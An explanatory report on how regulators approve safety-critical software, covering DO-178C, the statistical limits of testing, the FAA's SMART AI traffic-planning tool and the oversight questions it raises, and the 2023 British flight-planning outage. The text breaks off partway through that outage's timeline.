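# Whether regulators can oversee AI-built air traffic control and other safety-critical software

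## How safety-critical software is approved, and why testing alone cannot show that it is safe

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can directly contribute to death or serious injury. Such software moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors, controls the brakes in cars and shows air traffic controllers where the aircraft are. A public regulator must approve the software before a company can put it into an airliner or a reactor. In civil aviation, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

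The regulator sets requirements, accepts or rejects the developer's evidence that the software meets them, and supervises changes once the software is in service. The developer does the testing and keeps the records. Engineers use "assurance" to mean the evidence together with the argument that the system is safe enough for its use. A safety case is a structured version of that argument, which the developer writes for one stated setting.

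"AI-built" can mean two things. AI-written code is ordinary source code produced by a language model (a system trained on text, such as the one behind ChatGPT), and a person could in principle read it line by line. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data and is stored as numbers. An engineer who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about what the component will do with a given camera image. One product may contain both. As of late 2026, no published evidence shows that AI has written the software that keeps aircraft apart, so regulators can still prepare for the problem in air traffic control.

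### The steps of approval in aviation

The main standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA accepts it through an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular is not a regulation, and developers may propose another method, but those who choose DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) sets out nearly the same arrangement for Europe, where any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety.

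Safety engineers first assess how severe the consequences for the aircraft would be if a given function failed, and that severity determines the software's assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for failures with no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more objectives the developer has to meet and document.

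Ground systems have a companion standard, DO-278A, which Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools, describes as the main document that the FAA and EASA use to approve them. Its levels run from AL1 to AL6. According to LDRA, another toolmaker, five of these match the airborne levels, and the drafters added AL4 for ground systems where AL3 was too strict and AL5 too lenient. Air traffic control also relies more on existing products. The FAA's guidance for its own purchases, *Safety Risk Management* (2020), has an appendix on checking acquired systems against DO-278A. The FAA is in an odd position because it both runs American air traffic control and judges whether the systems are fit to use.

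Once the level is fixed, the developer writes requirements for the software, breaks them into more detailed ones, and writes code for each. Records link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions so that reviewers can find missing functions as well as code that no requirement calls for, since such code may do harm.

The developer then measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For example, a program might allow reverse thrust when (A or B) and C are true, where A means that the left wheels are on the ground, B means that the right wheels are, and C means that the pilot has pulled the lever. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)* uses the same formula to show how little the weaker coverage rules require. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, make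 each condition and the overall decision true once and false once. But a program with "or C" typed by mistake instead of "and C" would pass both tests, and it would allow reverse thrust in mid-air if the pilot pulled the lever.

Level A software has to meet a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage. As Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define it, the tests must show each condition independently and correctly affecting the outcome. Four tests do this for the example:

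| Test | A | B | C | Correct outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | allow | |
| 2 | false | false | true | refuse | only A differs from test 1 |
| 3 | false | true | true | allow | only B differs from test 2 |
| 4 | true | false | false | refuse | only C differs from test 1 |

Test 2 exposes the typing mistake. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination, so twenty conditions require at least 21 tests rather than about a million. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the rule difficult and its cost exorbitant. The rule also cannot reveal a bad requirement, because it measures only how well the tests exercise the existing code. The Boeing 737 MAX's software, for example, met its specification,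 but the specification was flawed.

DO-178C also requires independence for the more important checks, which means that someone other than the author of an item must verify it. That person may be a colleague at the same company. A tool may also replace a human check. If a tool replaces any step of the work and nobody verifies its output, the developer must qualify the tool, which means supplying assurance for the tool itself. The FAA circular lists five qualification levels. A tool that generates level A code needs the most demanding, TQL-1, because its mistakes go straight into the aircraft. A checking tool that can at worst overlook an error usually needs only TQL-5.

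The regulator reads only a small part of this material. A developer submits a few documents, chiefly a plan at the start and a summary at the end, and must make everything else available on request. At level D, the source code is not part of the approved design data. If the FAA chooses not to take part in a project's liaison process, the developer may count the liaison objectives as met once it has produced the documents. A change to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) also gave agency staff more latitude by deleting part of a chapter "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews".

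Changes go through a smaller version of the same process. The developer carries out a change impact analysis to determine what a modification affects and which checks to repeat. Before reusing older approved software, the developer must also review its service history for safety problems.

### What AI-written code and learned components break

A developer can take AI-written code through all of these steps, but the steps depend on people being able to read the material as fast as it is produced. A language model can generate tracing and coverage records in any quantity. Somebody still has to judge whether a link between a requirement and forty lines of code is correct.

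Using one model to write both the code and the tests weakens independence, because the same misreading of a requirement can appear in both, and the tests will then pass despite the error. The definition of independence was written when all developers were people, and it does not settle whether two sessions with the same model count as independent.

Tool qualification does little to help. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* describes a DO-178C supplement for tools that generate code from models. This is the nearest precedent for machine-written code, but those tools start from a precise modelling language, whereas a language model starts from prose. Nobody has a specification of how it should translate prose into code, so it is hard to see what an applicant for TQL-1 would test it against. In practice, the developer would leave the language model unqualified and verify everything it writes, so people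 would still have to read the code. The FAA circular allows a company to keep using its older DO-178B processes on new projects only if its development environment has not changed significantly, and adopting a language model is arguably a significant change.

Learned components undermine these steps more seriously, because they lack the structure that the steps examine. No line of code corresponds to "recognise a pedestrian", so tracing stops at the component's edge. Full coverage is trivial to achieve, because the program that multiplies the stored numbers has hardly any branches, and a handful of inputs will run all of it whether the component is good or useless. Retraining can change every number at once, so a change impact analysis cannot confine its review to one part of the component. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that inspecting structure requires the inspector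 to have access to the artefact and be able to interpret it, and that neither condition holds for a neural network, the usual form of learned component. Standards bodies are writing new rules for such components, but until those rules exist, the obvious fallback is to treat the component as a sealed box and test it for as long as necessary.

### How long is long enough

If a program fails at a constant average rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). A tester who has seen no failures, and who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, needs that chance to be no greater than 0.05, which requires at least ln 20 / p hours of testing, or about 3/p. The program must therefore run for about 3,000 hours (four months) without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand hours, and for about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) to show a rate below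 one in a billion hours.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in a civil airliner as the most frequently quoted limit. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Air traffic control had a comparable target in the FAA's Advanced Automation System, where a key computer could be out of service for a total of only 3 seconds a year.

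In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to reveal a single failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a laboratory testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

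Butler and Finelli also showed that testers cannot avoid impractically long testing by extrapolating from a program's improvement as they remove bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of its inputs after testers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. On the line fitted to these data, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the twenty-third to appear would take 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early and leaves the rare ones in place. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that every repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only direct way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program again for a long time. This is a serious problem for software that changes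 every week, because its record of running without failure comes from earlier versions.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial belief as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of it surviving a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the odds are therefore even that it will run for another thousand. For the odds to be even for a further million hours after the same test, the observer must, in effect, have believed from the start that the software was that reliable. Almost all of the confidence must come from evidence other than the test, and in practice it comes from how people developed the software.

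DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, set no numerical target for software because its drafters had examined methods of estimating error probabilities and found none that gave results they could trust. Level A describes how much work went into the software, and no accepted formula turns it into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini harshly criticized regulators for demanding a very low probability of failure and, since nobody can prove it, certifying by some other, insufficient method. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the debate, they acknowledge that some readers called this a caricature.

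The safety record of software certified under DO-178 supports the standard. Levy and Perl, citing a 2011 paper by John Rushby, repeat the claim that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in such software. The 737 MAX accidents happened after Rushby's paper, and the claim is still true only if "failure" means a departure from the specification. Even so, the record is remarkable, though it is evidence about software written by people, at the pace people work.

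### Ways round the problem

Computers are much faster than in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation now makes very large test campaigns feasible. It is then uncertain whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks each answer is correct. How much speed helps also depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, software that receives one input a day could be shown to meet their target in about 1.3 years, whereas a flight control system that takes ten inputs a second gains nothing. Systems that act only in an emergency are therefore easier to test. Under a 1991 British nuclear guide, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of that rate. Air traffic control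 is harder to test because it is a huge distributed system in constant use.

Engineers' most natural reply is to point to **operating history**. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to 3 minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But an old system's record is evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure that likeness for software. They also show how slowly confidence in a development method should grow. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed the next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. For a method with no history, which is where AI-written safety-critical code would start,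 the probability of success is one half.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testing the versions together cannot rule out such failures, because versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably run for a century without a joint failure. Several versions written by one language model seem even less likely to fail independently, since they share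 an author, though the experiment covered only human programmers.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, does not rely on statistics, and DO-178C has a supplement for it. Littlewood and Strigini raise two objections. Proofs can contain errors, which better tools can reduce. More seriously, a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. In 2011 they added that the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Proof suits AI-written code because a machine can check the proof however fast the code arrives. For learned components, proof becomes impractical at a fairly small size. Levy and Perl describe an exact proof for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, and say that the computation becomes intractable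 beyond a few thousand neurons (the units of such a network).

Their own proposal is for the regulator to ignore the system's inner workings. The regulator would publicly set an acceptable failure probability and a range of conditions, such as glare or a scratched lens for a car's emergency braking camera. The developer then takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly disturbed copies, and for each copy records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the tail of the curve gives the chance of an error. The developer averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the regulator's limit.

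A regulator with no access to the network and few specialists could repeat this test after every update, and the argument about acceptable risk would take place in public. On small collision-avoidance networks, the method came within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution, that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region, and that the certificate does not apply outside the tested conditions. They report no measurements for their braking example.

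The proposal also sets the limit at one in a billion per hour. Its margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of a sample can stray from the true average. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a hundred requires about 23,000 images. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images a second. The proposal looks useful for certifying modest claims about learned components, but it still has the problem Butler and Finelli identified, that confirming such low failure rates by testing takes impractically long.

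### Access, competence, authority and speed

If no test can settle whether the most critical software is safe, that judgment depends heavily on the people who oversee it. Overseers in different industries can be compared on four measures.

Access is whether the regulator, or anyone else independent of the maker, could see the code, the test records and the logs of the system in use. Having read a document counts for more than having the right to ask for it. Competence is whether those who looked could understand what they saw. A regulator that has every number in a neural network has complete access but may still be unable to judge the network.

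Authority is the power to refuse approval, order a change or switch a system off, and the practical ability to use that power. A regulator that also operates the system would have to close down its own service to switch it off. Speed is the time from a warning sign or a software change to an effective decision. Three months may be quick for a reactor whose software changes once in ten years, but far too slow for a program that its developer rewrites every two weeks.

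## The FAA's SMART traffic-planning tool

In September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) to plan air traffic around Washington, D.C. Fifty days later it extended the tool to the whole country. SMART recommends routes and departure times. The FAA says it plays no part in keeping aircraft apart, which would mean it is not safety-critical software. However, the FAA also bought the tool, runs it and judges whether it is safe, and has published very little that would let anyone else check the claim.

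### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

An air traffic controller watches a block of airspace, talks to the pilots in it and keeps their aircraft a set distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height. Most of a controller's decisions concern the next few minutes.

Traffic managers plan hours ahead. Suppose 60 flights are scheduled to cross one block of airspace between five and six o'clock, but thunderstorms will leave room for only 40. A traffic manager can delay some departures, send some flights around the storm, or both. A bad plan usually delays passengers, and controllers still have to keep the aircraft safely apart, however many arrive.

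SMART is a tool for traffic managers and part of a larger purchase, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace the ageing software at the FAA's national Command Center. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), FMDS uses flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate where traffic will exceed capacity. SMART is an "enhancement within FMDS" that uses the same data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft leave the ground. It went into use before FMDS was ready. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee in December that the agency had identified SMART as something it could try with airlines while FMDS was still in development.

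The tool draws on about 200 data streams. According to MeriTalk, these include weather, flight paths, airport capacity, controller staffing and air traffic control communications. Don Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* describes the method as predictive AI and machine learning rather than generative AI, the kind that writes text. SMART's forecasts therefore come from a learned component, and a reviewer could learn little about how good they are by reading the program. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

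Some lawmakers worry that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. The word suits language models, which can invent facts, better than forecasting models. A forecasting model can still be badly wrong, for example by predicting a gap in a line of storms that then closes, and its output looks the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Bedford gave the House subcommittee the example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm.

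Staff at a 24-hour SMART operations centre review each recommendation first, and Davis reports that local facilities can then reject it. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that, at the launch, the FAA said its own staff and the local managers at air traffic facilities would review every suggestion before anyone acted on it.

### From contract to national use in under five months

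As of April 2026, Congress had given the project no dedicated money, and Duffy said the agency had searched its "couch cushions" to get started. Bedford announced that three vendors had used more than 20 years of data to build digital twins (detailed simulations) of the national airspace, and admitted that the vendors had not been sure they could do it. According to FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026), the FAA stated in a pamphlet handed out at the same event that no software like this was on the market.

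Two months later, on 22 June, the FAA announced a contract for FMDS and SMART with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston software startup. The 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in the FAA announcement that the agency was embracing "commercially proven technology". Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use the company's Flyways AI, which KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* describes as a similar tool for airline dispatchers.

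Both statements can be true. An airline's dispatcher wants good routes for that airline's flights, while the FAA has to divide airspace among all the airlines. Littlewood and Strigini's general argument about operating history applies here. A good record for Flyways supports confidence in SMART only to the extent that the two are similar, and nobody outside the company and the FAA can say how similar they are.

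The FAA put SMART into limited use on 21 September at Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Duffy told the press, "We slow roll this", and suggested that travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, called the same day for the FAA to suspend SMART. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later Beyer helped lead a letter asking for a pause.

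More than two dozen House Democrats signed that letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, and they wanted answers by 19 October. On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They asked it to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments for SMART and FMDS, its plans for testing and certifying them, and whether it had set measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also asked why the FAA had started in some of the country's most congested airspace. Their letter set no deadline for the audit.

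Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the FAA extended SMART on 10 November to all 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic across the country. This was day 50 of the planned 90-day period, which would have ended on 20 December.

According to Davis, FAA officials said that phased testing, staff training and assessments had preceded the expansion. Bedford told the House subcommittee that people in the industry had asked to try the tool on routes outside the capital region. Their requests are a good reason to run a wider trial, but they don't show whether the first trial succeeded.

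Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to Bedford on 24 November to complain of the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep traffic moving if the tool went down, and requested a reply by 30 November. They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the expansion (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). The letter referred to the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, though the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor. The agency declined to comment to reporters and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

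At a House aviation subcommittee hearing on 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked Bedford for the benchmarks that would show whether SMART had been ready to expand. Bedford answered that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems. He named no specific benchmarks, MeriTalk reported. Johnson told him that in the rush to modernise "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

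The next day Duffy asked a Senate subcommittee for more money. The administration wants another $50.1 billion for aviation, including $600 million for strategic traffic flow tools, the category that includes SMART, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*.

### Can a planning tool endanger anyone?

The FAA says that SMART runs on separate software from the systems in towers and en route centres, that controllers keep sole authority over separation, and that people review every recommendation. "The machine never makes a decision," Buckendorf said in an NPR interview that KUNR carried. On this account, the worst SMART can do is waste time and fuel. The severity assessment that starts any approval would then produce a low assurance level, which would justify light testing. That would not be improper, since plenty of airport software needs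 no safety case.

Bedford promised in June that SMART and FMDS would ease controllers' workload, and Duffy said at the launch that SMART would reduce their stress. Bad advice from the tool could presumably add to their workload. For example, a forecast that underestimates a storm could leave one controller with far more aircraft than planned, making a mistake more likely. The country was already short of controllers in April, with about 11,000 certified against a target of 12,563, according to Washington Post figures cited in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*.

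Human review is a safeguard, but how well it works depends on the reviewers. The October letter to Duffy and Bedford cites research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, which gets worse when people are overworked. A manager who has seen a hundred sensible suggestions in a row may not check the next one carefully. The signatories had heard from several sources that frontline staff found out about the launch only days ahead or not at all, which would have left them little time to learn when to distrust the tool.

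The FAA could answer much of this by reporting the share of SMART's recommendations that staff reject. A share close to zero would mean either that the advice is excellent or that the review is a formality. An independent check of a sample of accepted recommendations would show which. The letter asks whether the FAA records overrides at all.

The line between planning and control is also unclear. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a shared view of the airspace "before flights depart", but also says SMART updates its forecasts and recommendations throughout the day as conditions change. At the launch, Bedford spoke of making "subtle trajectory changes". None of this is separating aircraft, and nobody has produced evidence that SMART does that. But advice about a storm twenty minutes away is closer to a controller's work than advice about next week's schedule, and the FAA has not published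 where it thinks planning ends and control begins.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has been more cautious than either side. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reported that the union said it had taken no part in the "design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to its effects. Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, told the December hearing that labour groups ought to be confirming it if controllers' work really was unchanged, but that he was hearing the opposite. The union does not make that claim in its published statement.

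The union does not oppose the idea of such a tool either. In April its president, Nick Daniels, said that controllers had lacked a system for managing the airspace "before the day even begins" (AVweb, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*). Dave Riley, a former controller, told reporters that SMART was a step in the right direction, but he thought the FAA was overselling it and that it would do little about the staff shortage.

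The airlines' position is less clear. Their trade association called SMART exciting and bold when it launched, but the October letter cites a Politico article from three days before the launch about airlines' "panic" over the tool. The airlines may like the plan but dislike the timetable.

Based on the public record, the FAA's claim that SMART cannot directly cause a collision is plausible, but its suggestion that the tool therefore has no bearing on safety is much less so. A safety risk assessment should establish how large the indirect risk is and what would reduce it, but the lawmakers who asked for one say they have not seen it.

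### What 180 rerouted flights can show

The FAA has published one set of results. In a statement on 10 November, it credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in its first weeks of use, or three or four a day. Each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons.

These figures measure efficiency, and they are weak evidence even of that. Saying that a flight saved 10 minutes requires an estimate of how long it would have taken on a route it never flew, and the statement, as Ryan reports it, doesn't explain how that estimate was made. If it came from SMART's own model, it isn't an independent test of the tool. The average also covers only the flights that staff agreed to reroute, and moving one flight ahead can delay another. A fair measure would compare total delay at the three airports with total delay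 on similar days without the tool.

The figures provide almost no evidence about safety. Even if an independent expert had checked all 180 uses and found no faults, which nobody claims, the 3/p rule would show with 95% confidence only that the fault rate was below 3/180, or about 1.7% per use. If SMART made 1,000 recommendations a day across the country (an invented figure), that result would be compatible with 16 faulty ones a day.

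Even the 1.7% figure is too favorable to the tool, because the rule assumes that the 180 cases are independent. Ten flights rerouted around the same storm on the same afternoon are closer to one case than to ten. All the flights were also in one region between late September and early November, so a tool could pass every test and still perform badly in summer thunderstorms, winter snow or another region.

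The best argument for what the FAA did is that national use could produce evidence of the tool's reliability much faster. At the Washington rate of 180 uses in 50 days, the FAA would take about 23 years to collect the 30,000 faultless uses required to support a claim of fewer than one fault in 10,000. But this argument works only if somebody is checking the uses and the FAA decided beforehand what result would make it stop. Bedford did not name a benchmark, and without one the agency can call almost any outcome a success.

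SMART is far easier to test than flight-control software because it predicts congestion and weather, and those predictions can be checked within hours or days. The FAA could run it in the background alongside the old traffic flow system, record what each predicted, and publish which was closer. With 22 centres, a few weeks would yield thousands of forecasts to score. The agency could also replay its worst days from the 20 years of data behind the digital twins, with some of the 200 data streams cut off, and check how good SMART's advice was.

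The October letter asks for much the same information about SMART's performance in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. Beyer went further in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, saying the FAA should demonstrate the tool's safety through controllers' feedback and "independently verified testing", and publish the findings. The FAA may well have run good tests already, but if so, it is hard to see what it gains by keeping the results from the people who fund the project.

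### The FAA as operator and regulator

The FAA judges its own product in air traffic control, unlike when it reviews an aircraft from Boeing or Airbus. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the service, and the FAA's *Safety Management System* page calls the organisation's controllers, technicians and engineers "the service providers".

The FAA's Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service oversees the agency's Air Traffic Organization. The service was set up in the mid-2000s within the aviation safety branch, outside the organization it oversees. It audits the organization, approves changes to the minimum distances between aircraft, and can order the correction of unsafe conditions. The heads of the service and the organization both ultimately answer to the FAA administrator, who has been promoting SMART since April.

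The oversight office approves only some changes. The Air Traffic Organization first assesses its own changes under a safety manual last updated in July, the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026). Its staff list what could go wrong, rate how severe and how likely each hazard is, and record the result in a document that managers sign. If a hazard is rated high risk, the oversight office must approve the safeguards. The organisation's own managers can accept most lesser risks and proceed. If they rated SMART as a planning aid with little effect on safety, they may not have needed the office's approval, and the decision would have depended on the judgment of the body that wanted to use the tool.

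It is not publicly known whether that happened. In the October letter, members of Congress asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk document, whether it had formally decided to put SMART into service, and whether the Air Traffic Organization or Duffy's department had made that decision. They also asked who oversees the tool, a basic fact they still did not know three weeks after the launch. The FAA's June announcement does not mention the oversight office, and press accounts of Bedford's testimony mention only the embedded safety officer. An embedded officer can see a great deal but is not as independent of the project as a separate office is.

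In its announcements about SMART, the FAA has not said how many people work in the oversight office, or whether any of them could evaluate a machine-learning forecast. When FedScoop asked in April whether the FAA would hire technologists for its custom AI software, a spokesperson said that existing employees and contractors would oversee the work. Peraton, itself a contractor, coordinates the 52 vendors in the wider modernisation programme.

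A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, may lead to some of the paperwork becoming public. It classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact and requires agencies to test such AI before deployment, train its operators and obtain an independent review of its likely effects. In the October letter, the signatories ask whether the department has put SMART in that category. They read the memorandum as also requiring a written record of any decision that SMART is not high-impact, so the department should have a document to show either way.

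Outside the FAA, the people asking questions about SMART have little power to act on the answers. The Democrats who signed the letters are in the House minority, which cannot issue subpoenas. GAO can demand records and publish what it finds, but it cannot order the FAA to switch anything off. It is also slow. According to FedScoop, GAO's audit of jamming and spoofing threats to FAA systems ran from April 2025 to September 2026. An audit of SMART that began in October 2026 and took as long would finish around March 2028, whereas the FAA went from first use of SMART to national use in 50 days.

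Congress as a whole has leverage because it can attach conditions to the $600 million, and it would be wise to do so early. While SMART remains optional, the FAA can turn it off and traffic managers can go back to working as they did in August. Once FMDS has replaced the old system and staff have built their routines around it, turning it off will disrupt air traffic service.

### Who wrote the code

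No public source shows that a language model wrote any of SMART's code. The FAA and Air Space Intelligence say SMART uses AI to make forecasts, but they do not say how programmers built it. Published accounts do not show that a language model wrote any of the FAA's other software either. The closest reported use of AI is at Peraton, which says it has deployed "agentic AI", software that carries out tasks with some independence, to manage the modernisation programme. According to FedScoop, it analyses about 1.5 million records a day, including work schedules and timelines, to find delays and gaps in supply. There is no mention of it writing code for air traffic systems.

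This silence is weak evidence, because many software companies now use coding models routinely and a vendor has no obvious reason to announce it. Whether a model wrote any of SMART's code may not matter much, because the forecasts pose the larger problem and would be just as hard to inspect if people had written all the code around them.

It will matter more for the FAA's next big purchase. The administration's request includes $7.2 billion for a common automation platform and new controller workstations, which would replace the separate systems that now manage air traffic. Duffy told the Senate subcommittee that four vendors are competing to develop the platform at their own expense and that the FAA would choose one. Controllers would rely on that software to keep aircraft apart. The FAA has not signed the contract, so it can still require the winner to disclose which parts a language model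 wrote and who checked them.

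## Air traffic control outages in Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2026

When a supplier's software or equipment fails in service, flights wait while the operator looks for the cause. A British flight-planning system stopped on 28 August 2023, and the FAA's telecommunications network became unstable on 13 November 2026. Both faults were in conventional technology, not AI, and neither led to an accident. But both operators took hours to trace the fault and depended on suppliers to fix it.

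### One valid flight plan

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates Britain's main provider of air traffic control, NATS (En Route) Plc, known as NERL. The operator and regulator are separate bodies, unlike in the United States. After the 2023 outage, the CAA appointed a panel of four outsiders, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

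An airline's flight plan lists waypoints, named points along the route. Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic, converts each plan to a standard format and adds more waypoints. A NERL system called FPRSA-R then picks out the British part of the route and passes it to controllers' workstations. Frequentis Comsoft built FPRSA-R, which entered service in 2018.

At 08:32 on a public holiday, FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It identified the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched for the exit point. It accepted only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan, so it rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it was the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft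 would pass long before it reached Britain. The program therefore calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it. FPRSA-R raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.

The backup then took over. It had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same hardware. It received the same flight plan and shut down in the same way. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

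NERL and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup existed mainly to cover hardware failures. NERL uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said that doing so elsewhere costs too much. A cheaper precaution would have been to keep the backup from receiving data that had just stopped the main system, and Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. NERL defended the shutdown because the program could not determine whether one plan was corrupt or many. That was a fair reason for caution after the first failure, but sending the same plan through identical software could only produce the same result. The panel concluded that the system should have been able to set the plan aside.

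Duplicate waypoint names were a known problem. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and NERL had told Frequentis Comsoft in its design document to allow for them. The company said the coding was more complex than expected and its programmers missed that piece of logic. Tracing each requirement to its code is supposed to catch this kind of omission, but neither the supplier's tests nor NERL's acceptance tests caught this one.

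Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the flight from Los Angeles, since FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans without trouble. The panel was less forgiving, rightly, because a tester working from the requirement doesn't need to foresee a specific flight. A simple test might still have missed the fault, which appeared only when the duplicates lay on either side of British airspace, the second was near the exit and missing from the original plan, and the true exit point was also missing.

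By the 3/p rule, processing the 15 million plans without a failure supports only a claim of fewer than one failure in 5 million plans. FPRSA-R handled roughly 3 million plans a year, so that record was compatible with a shutdown about every 20 months.

### Four hours to reach the supplier

NERL's engineers provide support in levels. A generalist is always on site, a specialist in the system is on call at weekends and on holidays, and a design expert works office hours. They contact the manufacturer only as a last resort.

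| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering flight data by hand |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 09:06 | NERL contacts the on-call specialist, who works remotely |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
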